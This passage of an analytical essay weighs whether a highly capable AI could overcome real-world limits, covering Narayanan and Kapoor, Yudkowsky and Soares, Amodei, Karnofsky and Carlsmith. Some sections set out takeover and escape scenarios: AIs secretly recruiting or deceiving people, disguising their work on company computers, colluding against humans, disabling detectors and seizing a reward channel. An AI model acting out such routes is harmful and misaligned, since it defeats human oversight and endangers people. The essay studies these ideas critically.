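Each stage has its own speed, and faster invention doesn't necessarily speed up the later stages. Narayanan's example is the electrification of factories. At first, many owners replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, after they had rearranged their factories around many small motors and reorganised the work. A better motor would have done little to speed up those changes.

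A September 2025 guide in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology distinguishes deployment from diffusion. A company can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they may not use it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day.

OpenAI then released GPT-5, which chose the model automatically, and the use of thinking models rose dramatically. So some of the delay came from a menu that few people bothered to use, and a better product removed that delay. Other delays are harder to remove. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though everyone can see the harm in failing to modernise it.

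Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI often speeds up a part of the work that wasn't the bottleneck. Prospect cites the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group that uses more than 250 AI models and yet has increased its number of radiologists by 55 per cent. Demand for scans may explain much of that increase, but the example shows that a hospital can automate many tasks without needing fewer specialists. In competitive fields such as the law, the gains from faster work can cancel out. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write twice as many documents, neither is more likely to win and the judge has more to read.

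### Whether self-improvement removes the limits

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI couldn't overcome all these delays by redesigning itself, because many of the limits on its power are external to it. A hospital's liability for a wrong diagnosis, for example, doesn't depend on the AI's design, so the AI can't remove it by improving its own code. They add that many of the limits *should* be external, because deployment gives people their best chance to influence what the technology does. In a 2025 post, they conclude that there is no threshold of capability beyond which AI's effects will suddenly arrive.

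External limits can still change depending on what an AI can do. If a system made far fewer diagnostic errors than doctors, insurers might charge less to cover it and hospitals might face lawsuits for not using it. Liability would then speed up adoption. A limit that people have chosen also lasts only as long as they keep to it, which may be difficult if their competitors don't.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe their main claim, that a long chain of causes connects a new capability to its effects on society, as very weak and almost a tautology. That claim is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how long each link in the chain takes. They also make stronger claims. Narayanan expects the effects to unfold over decades, and the guide says that the world in 2027 will look "pretty much like the world in 2025". Evidence for these forecasts has to come from measuring the obstacles.

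The two acknowledge that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Scott Alexander, who helped write the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* and has published a reply to them, considers self-improvement one of the main points in dispute. The two are expanding the essay into a book, which they plan to publish in 2027. Their question of whether AI is normal has spread well beyond computer science. Thompson (2026) treats it as the fundamental question in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*.

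In February 2026, they and several co-authors proposed a way to measure one of the obstacles, the unreliability of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user). The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that they want developers to measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind.

If an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result, it completes a 100-step task only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. An agent can therefore look nearly perfect on short tests and still be too unreliable for long jobs. Better AI can remove this unreliability, unlike the wait for a five-year clinical trial. It slows adoption only until developers fix it, and a small improvement in each step could make adoption rise abruptly.

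### Disagreement about ends

More laboratories, better products or faster regulators would reduce most of the friction described so far. They would also reduce some political friction, as when an understaffed agency takes three years to read an application. But some political friction comes from the disagreement about ends that Carrico described, which a better answer doesn't settle.

Suppose an AI designs a machine that removes carbon dioxide from the air at almost no cost. Governments then have to decide how much to remove, a choice nobody could make before. A low-lying island state wants the pre-industrial climate back, while a country with frozen ports might prefer to keep some of the warming. They can want different things even if they agree on every fact and forecast.

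There may not even be a majority view for the AI to discover. Imagine three equal groups of voters choosing between nuclear power, wind power and carbon removal:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nuclear | Wind | Removal |
| 2 | Wind | Removal | Nuclear |
| 3 | Removal | Nuclear | Wind |

Two of the three groups prefer nuclear to wind, two prefer wind to removal, and two prefer removal to nuclear. Whichever option wins, a majority would rather have one of the others. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century. An AI that could read every voter's mind would find these same preferences and no option that beats both of the others. The voters can still decide by agreeing on a procedure, such as holding two votes in a fixed order, but the order determines the result, and they may disagree about the order.

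Intelligence can still help with many political disputes. Some rest on factual mistakes, which better evidence may correct. In others, one side can compensate the other. If a plan is worth 30 million pounds to one town and costs its neighbour 10 million, both are better off if the first town pays the second any amount between those sums, and a clever negotiator might find a deal they had missed. Compensation works less well when people refuse to put a price on what they stand to lose, such as a burial ground or their independence.

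*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a philosophical draft written for the collection *Computers with Salaries and Cemeteries* (2026), applies this objection to the benefits that enthusiasts promise. It cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who has written of AI fixing the climate, and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, who favours building data centres at full speed on the grounds that the world won't meet its climate goals anyway. The draft responds that problems like climate change are hard partly because solving them requires huge numbers of people to act against their short-term interests. It adds that a solution would have to work, arrive in time, use affordable resources and be morally acceptable to everyone.

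The last condition is too demanding. Hardly any successful policy has been acceptable to everyone, and some technologies spread without anyone agreeing on a common goal. A household may install solar panels just to save money. The draft allows that an AI might find a solution to climate change that is cheap and easy to carry out. Such a solution would remove much of the coordination problem, because cutting emissions would no longer go against anyone's short-term interests.

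The draft is more convincing about Schmidt's gamble. Extra emissions from data centres are a known harm, while the benefit depends on a superintelligence arriving soon, having the right abilities and finding a solution that people will adopt. Anyone proposing the gamble should estimate each of these. The draft also needs such estimates to show that the gamble is a bad one, and it doesn't give them. A small amount of extra warming might be worth accepting for a good enough chance of cheap clean energy.

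Disagreement about goals is less of an obstacle in the fearful version of the argument, where an AI seizes power, because that AI could ignore people's wishes in a way that one promising to solve their problems could not. It might even exploit their disagreements by offering each side help against the other. People's objections would slow it down only if they could act on them, for example by cutting off its electricity or refusing to repair its machines.

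## The case that a capable enough AI would overcome the limits

People who expect AI to get past these limits answer that friction is a problem, and that intelligence is good for solving problems. A capable manager finds another supplier when one fails, and a capable scientist looks for a quicker way to answer the same question when an experiment takes too long. A far more capable AI should be better still at this, so we can't infer what would slow it down from what slows people down today.

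Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the research institute MIRI, take this side in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, they make the basic case that AI is dangerous, tell a story about how disaster might happen, and discuss what to do. They offer the story only as an example, so their prediction has to rest on more general arguments. They also address real-world limits in their chapter "We'd Lose". According to *Resources for Chapter 6*, a page of the book's online supplement, the questions they answer there include how an AI stuck inside a computer could threaten anyone and whether an AI would take a long time to develop a decisive technological advantage.

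The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor. The project disagrees with them most about recursive self-improvement. It expects this to begin within two to ten years and to make most claims about what AI can't do irrelevant. But much of the reply doesn't depend on that forecast.

### Dominance over other animals

People decide how much forest chimpanzees keep, even though chimpanzees are stronger. The usual explanation is that people are cleverer. By the same reasoning, an AI much cleverer than people might decide how much of the world people keep.

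The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, points out that humans came to dominate even though extra neurons seem to bring diminishing returns. A human brain has about 86 billion of them, 113 times as many as a cat's, and he doubts that people are that much smarter in absolute terms. Yet people have remade the planet and gone to the Moon. (Elephants have three times as many neurons as people and have done neither, though Gwern thinks their enormous bodies use up many of them.)

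But as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, brains alone don't explain human power. In the comments on a list of AI dangers that Yudkowsky published in 2022, one reader pointed out that other animals can hardly coordinate, whereas the first human-level AIs will arrive in a world where people already do. Another reader replied that AIs should coordinate better than people, because they could read one another's code and learn directly from one another's experience. A third doubted that early AIs could do this, since developers don't normally train systems to share their mental states.

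The comparison shows that one species can gain nearly complete control over others that are stronger than it is. A defender who predicts the same for AI must also assume that it would happen quickly. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old and spent almost all of that time without writing or factories. An AI could start from our written knowledge, but its opponents would have that knowledge too, along with armies and control of its data centre.

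Yudkowsky and Soares give a faster example, the Spanish conquistadors, in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another page of the supplement. They argue that fairly small advantages in technology and planning have repeatedly let one group dominate another. Hernán Cortés brought down the Aztec Empire in about two years, but he had tens of thousands of local allies who resented Aztec rule, and smallpox killed many of the defenders. His victory is better evidence that a newcomer can exploit existing quarrels than that one can win by cleverness alone.

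### Speed and copying

A human expert takes decades to train and can't be copied, but once a company has trained an AI, it can run as many copies as it has computers for. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects that the computers used to train a powerful AI could then run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

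Yudkowsky and Soares use a much higher figure. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while by their account even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. Suppose that it takes 1,000 transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of one nerve impulse. A machine could then think faster than a person by a factor of

1,000,000,000 / (1,000 × 100) = 10,000.

At that speed, a year's thinking takes about 53 minutes.

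They present this as an illustration of how fast human-style thinking could go in principle. Yet in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, also in the supplement, they write that superintelligences running on existing hardware would "likely" be able to think at least 10,000 times faster than people. That turns a claim about what is physically possible into one about what is probable. Amodei's estimate has a firmer basis because he derives it from how quickly existing systems read and write a page. He adds that larger models have tended to run more slowly, which has roughly cancelled out the gains from faster chips.

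Thinking faster doesn't shorten the wait for an experiment's result. An AI that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a person could do about 1,150 years' worth of thinking during six weeks spent growing a culture. It could plan for every possible result, but it would still have to wait to learn which one occurred. One participant in a discussion on Understanding AI makes the same point about rockets, which somebody would still have to build and test.

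Copying an AI helps more than speeding it up when experiments can run in parallel. Ten thousand copies can supervise ten thousand experiments if there are enough laboratories. The copies don't help when each experiment depends on the result of the last. So speed and copying could make thinking abundant, but the prediction that AI would overcome the limits also requires that it can get laboratories and materials quickly, and that few of the necessary steps have to happen in sequence.

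### Better experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI would need some physical tests, but they think the tests probably wouldn't hinder a superintelligence much. They point out that algae are tiny solar-powered factories that can double their numbers in less than a day, so machines of this kind are plainly possible. They add that evolution produces clumsy designs, which an engineer could avoid by starting afresh. A nerve in the giraffe, for example, travels all the way down the neck and back up because evolution kept adjusting a layout that had made sense in fish.

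Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the physicist Richard Feynman, who calculated in 1959 that all the information in the world's books would fit into a speck of dust one two-hundredth of an inch wide. The storage element in a modern two-terabyte memory card is about five times as wide as Feynman's speck and holds one fifty-seventh as much. For Yudkowsky and Soares, this shows how well rough physics can predict technology. But although Feynman's calculation was sound, a huge industry has taken more than sixty years to get this close. They expect AIs to go much faster, but neither the algae example nor Feynman's calculation shows how many tests an AI would need.

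Narayanan and Kapoor cite self-driving cars as an example of slow learning, because developers needed over two decades to gather experience safely. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours. It attributes the delay largely to how inefficiently the cars learned from data. Future AIs may learn more efficiently, and the project sees no reason to assume that their efficiency will stop at the human level.

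A reader who had taught people to ride motorcycles wasn't convinced that data efficiency explained the difference. To turn right, a rider first turns the handlebars slightly left, and beginners do this without being told or realising it. The reader suspected that evolution had already built the circuits for this and that beginners were connecting them to a new machine. If so, counting only the ten hours of lessons leaves out most of the training. An AI might also bring skills from other tasks, but then its earlier training should be counted too.

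Showing that a car drives safely takes longer than learning to drive it. American road deaths run at roughly one per 100 million miles. If a self-driving car were exactly that dangerous, the chance of its covering m miles without a death would be

e^(−m/100,000,000).

Suppose a regulator won't approve a self-driving car until it has gone so far without a fatal crash that a car only as safe as the average human driver would have less than a 5% chance of doing the same. That takes about 300 million miles, however well the car drives. Ten thousand cars could cover the distance in a year at 30,000 miles each, and the regulator might accept near misses or simulations as evidence instead. Still, some of the delay comes from what other people require before they trust a result, and an AI can't remove that requirement just by being right.

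### Acting through other people

An AI without a body can still place orders, pay wages and give instructions. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligent systems to get around bottlenecks partly by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. It also argues that the boldest users, not the most cautious, set the pace of adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed to hospitals that were slow to adopt prediction software, but the project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to decide.

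Both sides can be right about their own examples, because how far an AI could get by finding willing people depends on how many others could stop them. If any one of ten people can act alone, work can start as soon as the boldest is willing, but if all ten must agree, it has to wait for the slowest. A doctor can consult a chatbot between appointments, but a new power line may need permission from every district it crosses.

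The project thinks that adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces matters most. It concedes that adoption in industry faces more barriers, especially where it requires building robots and refitting factories, but expects AI to help overcome them. Those barriers matter to the argument for fearing AI, because an AI that wanted to do without people would need its own industry.

An AI that recruits people in secret also risks being reported. Suppose that it approaches strangers for help, and that each has a 1% chance of agreeing and a 1% chance of reporting it. After 100 approaches, the chance that at least one has agreed is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and the chance that at least one has reported it is the same. The AI could improve these odds by choosing people well, or by placing orders that look like ordinary business. So the argument shows that having no hands is a weak safeguard,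 but predicting a takeover also requires assuming that enough of the right people would keep helping before others noticed and intervened.

The project expects that people can put some obstacles in the way before superintelligence exists. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research. It is consistent to think that politics can restrain the companies building such a system but couldn't restrain the system once it existed.

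### Amodei's middle position

Amodei imagines an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, running as millions of copies, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". This is far short of an all-powerful AI. He rejects both the idea that such an AI would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little. He used the same definition later in *The Adolescence of Technology*, when he wrote about the dangers.

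To work out what such a system could do, he asks about the marginal returns to intelligence. An air force with too few planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and similarly, a laboratory with too little data may gain little from better analysis. He lists five things that can limit progress even when intelligence is plentiful: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, processes too complex or chaotic to predict, constraints from people and their laws, and the laws of physics.

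Some of these limits weaken over time. An AI might replace a test on live animals with one on cells, help build the particle accelerator that supplies the missing data, or find ways to run clinical trials with less bureaucracy. Amodei expects intelligence to gradually find ways around every limit except physical law.

On this basis he guesses that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of the progress in biology. He thinks better researchers could make these discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that they depend on skill rather than luck. Some also could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise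 they could use it to edit genes.

These are reasonable grounds for a guess, but hindsight makes them look stronger than they are. Bacteria have many odd features, and nobody in the 1980s knew which one would prove so useful. An AI would have to test the unpromising ones too. Scientists who make several discoveries may also have better equipment and more assistants because of the first.

Amodei is very sceptical about getting 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others. Some readers thought he was too cautious. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one complained that he gives no argument for AI staying only slightly smarter than the smartest people for 5 to 10 years. But in a note to his essay, which the discussion quotes, he says he expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks the effect on the world will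 be smaller than people imagine because the returns to intelligence diminish. This answers the complaint only if the other limits hold even against the better AI, and he doesn't show how long they would.

His account of clinical trials gives a good example of a limit loosening. He argues that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether they work at all. By a common statistical rule of thumb, each group in a trial needs about

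16 / d²

patients, where d is the drug's average benefit divided by the natural variation between patients. If d is 0.2, each group needs 400 people. If d is 0.8, it needs only 25. A better drug can therefore need a much smaller trial. (A trial of 25 people would almost certainly miss a side effect that strikes one patient in 1,000, so regulators would still have a reason to ask for more.)

In the drug programme that took ten years, instant analysis saved only two. Suppose that the AI also finds candidates good enough to cut the trials from five years to two. With three years for approval and manufacture, the programme now takes

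0 + 2 + 3 = 5 years.

The process is twice as fast as before, instead of 1.25 times as fast. But approval and manufacture now take three fifths of the time, so even eliminating the trials would only cut the total to three years.

Amodei notes that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks about two months would have been possible. Those vaccines had unusual advantages, including enormous public funding and a pandemic that quickly showed whether vaccinated people were falling ill less often. Trials of a treatment for ageing would not produce a quick result, and there is no obvious substitute for one. Amodei admits that AI might double the human lifespan within the 5 to 10 years he discusses without anyone being able to tell by then.

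### Forecasting a chaotic world

Some limits may remain however long an AI works on them. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, think trained people already forecast elections about as well as anyone can. The AI Futures Project agrees that some error is irreducible but questions whether the limit is exactly at the level of human skill. It says someone in 1980 might have thought that no one could forecast better than professional pundits, but teams of amateur forecasters have since done so. The project grants that forecasting may be close to its limit.

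In *Superintelligence is not omniscience* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson give a more principled argument that performance on some tasks has a low ceiling. In a chaotic system, tiny errors in measuring the present grow exponentially and soon ruin a prediction. In their example, detailed weather forecasts more than about ten days ahead are worse than guesses based on local climate records.

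Suppose, for illustration, that errors in a weather forecast double every 1.5 days. An initial error E grows after t days to

E × 2^(t/1.5).

If instruments become ten times as accurate, the error starts at a tenth of its former size and takes about 5 days longer (1.5 × log₂10) to reach any given level.

| Improvement in measurement | Extra days of useful forecast |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 5 |
| 1,000 times | 15 |
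| 1,000,000 times | 30 |

Each further tenfold improvement in measuring the starting conditions adds another five days to the forecast. These gains can't continue forever, because quantum physics limits how exactly anyone can measure those conditions. Even an AI with unlimited computing power couldn't predict whether it will rain in a particular village on a particular afternoon next year.

Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain may also make people harder to manipulate. Individual neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically or predictably, and Heninger and Johnson say that nobody yet knows how much of this chaos affects the brain as a whole. But salespeople and swindlers already manipulate people without modeling anyone's neurons.

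Readers of their post replied that a planner can choose plans that don't depend on impossible forecasts. A farmer who can't predict next summer's rain can build a reservoir. A good pinball player keeps the ball within reach of the flippers and away from the parts of the table where its path is hardest to predict. Frequent correction also helps. In the weather example, an uncorrected error grows about a hundredfold in ten days but only about 59% in one day, so someone who could measure and correct the weather daily would never need a ten-day forecast.

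Gwern quotes a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, from a lecture in about 1950, that people would predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. Weather forecasts have improved greatly since then, but people still can't steer a storm, because control takes power over a system as well as knowledge of it. Chaos rules out an AI that foresees everything, and it weakens arguments that need a long and exact chain of predictions. But it does little to limit an AI that can prepare for events it can't predict, as people do when they build reservoirs.

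### Problems too hard to compute

Computational complexity is the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For some problems, the work grows so fast that better computers hardly help. If each extra item doubles the work, a computer 1,000 times as fast can handle only about ten more items.

Some critics have concluded that AI can't transform the world. As Gwern reconstructs their argument, most important tasks are so difficult that even the best AI would solve only slightly larger problems than people can. Solving those problems would bring only slightly larger rewards, which would have small effects in the long run. He thinks every step of this argument is doubtful or false.

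A computational problem is often hard only when it requires a perfect answer in the worst case. The travelling salesman problem, for example, asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible route, which would be close enough for a delivery company.

A nearly correct answer is sometimes useless, as with a password, and good encryption relies on this. But Gwern points out that spies rarely attack the mathematics. According to the documents leaked by Edward Snowden, America's National Security Agency intercepted computers in the post to tamper with them, tapped cables and obtained keys by other means. An AI facing an impossible calculation could likewise look for a way to avoid it, but it would then face ordinary practical limits, such as needing access and opportunity.

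Small improvements can also bring large rewards. Suppose a shipping company takes in £100 million and spends £97 million, making a profit of £3 million. If better route planning cuts its costs by 1%, its profit rises to £3.97 million, almost a third more. It can invest the extra money to gain further on its rivals, but it doesn't necessarily deliver a third more parcels. The example is therefore stronger evidence that AI will win contests than that it will solve every problem.

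The technologist Ramez Naam argued that if the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its human designers could design one only √2 ≈ 1.4 times as intelligent as they are, about 70% of its own level. Gwern replies that the AI could match its own level simply by copying itself. He also objects that Naam holds computing power fixed, although an AI might acquire more of it. This second objection keeps further improvement possible, but it relies on an assumption about how quickly the AI could obtain chips and electricity.

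Gwern concludes that complexity theory shows at most that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent. He thinks setting a tighter limit requires a much more detailed analysis that links computing resources to abilities, and abilities to economic or military results. Claiming that there is no relevant limit requires the same analysis. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes a way to do it for one technology at a time. Researchers would define the technology concretely, state their assumptions about the number, speed and equipment of the AIs, and then estimate how much time or what resources the work would take. One of its examples is a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onward. Physics may permit such a probe, but an estimate of when AIs could build one would have to account for the factories, fuel and failed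 prototypes.

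## Arguments that do not predict an all-powerful AI

Estimates like these matter most to people who predict that AI will overcome the limits, but people can worry about AI without predicting that. Engineers sometimes design for situations they never expect to meet, and they can test a design against an imagined all-powerful AI in the same way. Other writers argue that AI systems about as capable as people would be dangerous enough to worry about.

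### The omni test

In his book with Soares, Yudkowsky forecasts that a superintelligence would defeat us. But in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, an entry last updated in 2016, he also uses the idea of an all-powerful AI in a way that doesn't depend on this forecast. He asks designers to suppose that their AI suddenly became "omniscient and omnipotent", so that it knew every fact and could bring about any outcome just by choosing it. If it would then do something terrible, he counts that as a bug in the present design, whether or not the AI will ever have such powers. A design passes this "omni test" if the AI would stay harmless or would stop and ask its users what to do. The test assumes that the AI has two of the three omnipredicates, but doesn't assume the third, perfect goodness.

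He makes a comparison with a rocket. Suppose NASA found that its engines would explode whenever four planets lined up. The engineers would fix the fault even if the next alignment were a century away, because a program that blows up the rocket in one odd case is probably mishandling some more general case, which may come up sooner.

The test affects how an AI should be designed. Suppose programmers plan to watch an AI for unexpected gains in ability and press a pause button if they see one. The plan works only if the AI gains ability slowly enough for people to react. Yudkowsky would prefer the AI to detect the gain itself and pause until someone approves it. A list of forbidden plans has a similar weakness, because the AI may think of a harmful plan that isn't on the list. An AI restricted to approved kinds of plan would ignore its new options until its users had approved them.

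Someone can accept everything Kelly, Narayanan and Kapoor say about slow experiments and slow institutions and still apply the test. Yudkowsky calls estimating an AI's real capabilities "a reasonable project", and he suggests physical barriers, such as a metal cage that blocks radio signals, in case the design fails. He objects only to making such barriers the first line of defence.

It does need a more modest forecast, of how likely the AI is to turn out much more powerful than its designers expect. Correcting a rocket's software takes little work, and the planets will line up eventually, but redesigning an AI for powers it never acquires might take a great deal of work. As with Roache's precautions, whether the redesign is worth doing depends on that likelihood.

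### Starting with unlimited computing power

Yudkowsky recommends a related research method. The entry *unbounded analysis* describes it as asking how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power before asking how to do so on a real computer.

The entry's main example is chess. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how to play perfectly by examining every legal sequence of moves to the end of the game and choosing the move with the best result that the opponent can't prevent. No computer will ever do this, because there are too many possible games. Shannon estimated about 10¹²⁰, so a machine that checked a billion billion games a second would need about 10¹⁰² seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. He then turned to practical shortcuts, such as looking a few moves ahead and counting the pieces. It took another 47 years and several new ideas before Deep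 Blue beat the world champion.

Shannon's procedure was an advance even though it was impossible to carry out. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe had argued, correctly, that a famous chess-playing machine must have a person hidden inside it. But he also argued that no machine could ever play chess, because no move follows from the position as each step of a sum follows from the last. He lacked the idea of searching through possible moves, and a more powerful machine wouldn't have given it to him. People who can't say how they would solve a problem with unlimited computing power are confused about the problem itself, and Yudkowsky thought this was true of AI safety.

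An exact description also makes mistakes easier to find. AIXI, devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is a mathematical description of an agent that uses unlimited computing power to get as much reward as it can. Because the description was complete, critics could show that such an agent would try to take control of the channel that delivers its rewards, and nobody could reply that they had meant something else.

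The method can also remove the difficulty it was supposed to expose. Suppose researchers want to know how an AI could trust a successor it designs. If they let the first AI simulate the second exactly, it doesn't need to trust it. But the first AI must then be larger than its successor, and the researchers wanted to understand successors at least as capable as their makers. The entry suggests that one sign of this mistake is that the paper was too easy to write.

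Used properly, unbounded analysis separates the two things that the four-step inference conflates. Shannon showed what perfect chess play would require, but his procedure gave nobody a reason to expect a computer champion by any particular date. Users of the method say openly that they ignore friction, so ignoring it is not a valid objection, but a critic can ask whether the results apply to real AI. A real AI has to take shortcuts, which may give it faults that the ideal agent lacks, and it may never be able to do the harm that the ideal agent would do.

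### What cryptographers pay for a worst case

Cryptographers also design against opponents with unlimited computing power, and they know what this requires. The classic example is the one-time pad. The sender shifts each letter of the message forward through the alphabet by an amount set by the matching letter of a random key, with A counting as 0, B as 1 and so on. With the key SXZO, the message STAY becomes KQZM.

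A spy who intercepts KQZM and tries every possible key will find STAY, but will also find FLEE, using the key FFVI, and every other four-letter word, each using a different key. Since all the keys were equally likely, the spy learns only the length of the message. Shannon proved in the 1940s that no amount of computing power can change this.

This kind of security requires a key as long as the message, and nobody may use the key twice. Anyone who wants to send a five-gigabyte film must first have delivered five gigabytes of key in secret. Shannon also proved that no cipher can provide this security with a shorter key.

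Most ciphers in use are designed to resist an opponent with limited computing power. A 128-bit key, which fits on one line of paper, has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine that tried a billion billion a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. Nobody has proved that there is no faster way to break these ciphers. People use them anyway because years of attempts to break the good ones have failed, and ciphers that would resist an opponent with unlimited computing power are so inconvenient.

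An embassy can use a one-time pad, which even infinite computing power can't break, without predicting that its enemy has infinite computers. It has decided that a few messages are worth the trouble. AI designers can likewise assume the worst without predicting it, as long as they are prepared to say what the drawbacks are and why the protection is worth them.

The comparison is imperfect because the one-time pad protects against an opponent with unlimited computing power, but not one with unlimited abilities of every kind. A burglar can defeat it by copying the key. Yudkowsky's test removes every limit, and since no barrier would hold an omnipotent opponent, a design can pass only if the AI isn't an opponent, as he intends. Designers therefore can't get closer to passing by building stronger barriers, whereas a cryptographer can make a cipher harder to break by using a longer key.

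### Systems that are safe because they are limited

The omni test rejects some systems that would never hurt anyone. Suppose an AI's only aim is to book the cheapest flight. It would compare prices if it had a web browser and £300, but it might force an airline to give its tickets away if it had unlimited power, so it fails the test. Yet people routinely accept safety that depends on limited power. They keep pet cats, for example, even though a cat would be dangerous if it weighed 200 kilograms.

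Developers do put their designs into more powerful systems, though, whereas cats don't grow to that size. The test is more reasonable for an AI whose developers plan to keep extending its powers than for one that will do a single job until somebody replaces it.

In the comments on Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, a commenter called Paul raised a related difficulty. He asked whether a system made of many AIs, or a world containing many, must stay safe even if one of them becomes omniscient and the others don't. He thought this would be nice to have but "pretty ambitious", and that designers could sometimes say fairly precisely how large a gap was safe. The reply was that the system should detect when one part gets too far ahead, and then limit that part or shut down. But someone still has to decide how large a lead to allow. The detector also has to work against a part that has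 already got ahead, which it can't do if that part is omnipotent and tries to switch it off.

The test is also a poor guide when every available design fails. It doesn't distinguish an AI that would be dangerous with twice its present power from one that would need a million times as much, although that difference matters when choosing between them. Bridge engineers design for several times the heaviest load they expect, rather than for an infinite load. AI developers could likewise ask how much more capable a system would have to become before it was dangerous. They would then have to rely on estimates of capabilities, which Yudkowsky wanted to avoid because he thought people were bad at making them.

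### Hundreds of millions of human-level AIs

Some arguments that AI is dangerous don't assume a superintelligence. Holden Karnofsky (2022) argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, that AIs no smarter than people could overpower humanity because there might be so many of them.

He relies on the fact that developing an AI takes far more computing than running it. Using figures based on a report by Ajeya Cotra, he supposes that the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ calculations to train and 10¹⁴ calculations a second to run. The computing power that went into training could then run the AI for

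10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 300 million years. That is enough for some 300 million copies working for a year each, over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves. If each copy cost ten times as much to run, there would still be about 30 million. The copies could also earn money to rent more computers, and look for ways to run more copies on the same ones.

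Karnofsky takes several real-world limits seriously. He accepts that people could switch off the servers, so the AIs would need sites of their own. They might pay, deceive or threaten people into renting property for them, or make a company's computers appear to be doing the company's work. From there they would have to make money, build or take over robots, and develop weapons. He also argues that we can't rely on rival AIs to keep each other in check if they would rather cooperate with one another than with us.

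But he asks readers to suppose that people "for some weird reason" keep building AIs that work together to overthrow humanity, and he leaves the reasons to other posts. In this post he argues that such an attempt would be feasible, but he gives no probability that one will happen.

He also says little about how long anything would take. Extra copies can do more thinking, but the plan also requires factories, weapons and electricity. Vinding makes this point about self-improvement in his 2022 post *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*. In an excerpt from his book *Reflections on Intelligence*, which appears beside the post on his site, he writes that if a million times as many agents suddenly set to work on better software, hardware production and energy would soon become the bottlenecks. A delay would matter more to the AIs than to a drug company, because they would be running on other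 people's computers while they waited.

Having so many copies also makes secrecy harder. If each of 300 million copies had a one in a million chance of giving the plan away, about 300 would do so. Karnofsky expects scattered incidents of this kind and doubts that they would make the world stop using AI. He compares the situation to a revolution, in which people quickly start fighting once they see a chance of winning.

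He also compares the AIs to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. That would be alarming, but those people would have their own power stations, so nobody here could cut off their electricity. The AIs would start without that protection, and getting it is the part of the plan that would be hardest to hide.

### Carlsmith's six premises

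Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, does estimate the probability of disaster. He argues that all of the following might be true by 2070:

1. People can affordably build AI systems that outdo the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, and that also make plans and understand the uses of power.
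2. There are strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would seek it but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in this way and cause over a trillion dollars of damage between them.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
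6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gives each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, then multiplies the probabilities. He put the first premise at about 65% and the whole argument at about 5%, which implies roughly 8% for the other five premises together (0.05/0.65). In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. He calls the estimates unstable and subjective, and notes that his friends and colleagues mostly already worry about AI. He also considers the total a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, because such a catastrophe could happen in other ways.

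None of Carlsmith's premises requires an all-powerful AI. He warns that "better than human" doesn't mean "arbitrarily capable", and that people shouldn't assume AI could have every physically possible ability. He also doesn't assume that AI will improve suddenly, that it will redesign itself, or that one system will pull ahead of the rest. Many AIs could leave people powerless while competing with one another, much as chimpanzees have little say in a world that no single human rules.

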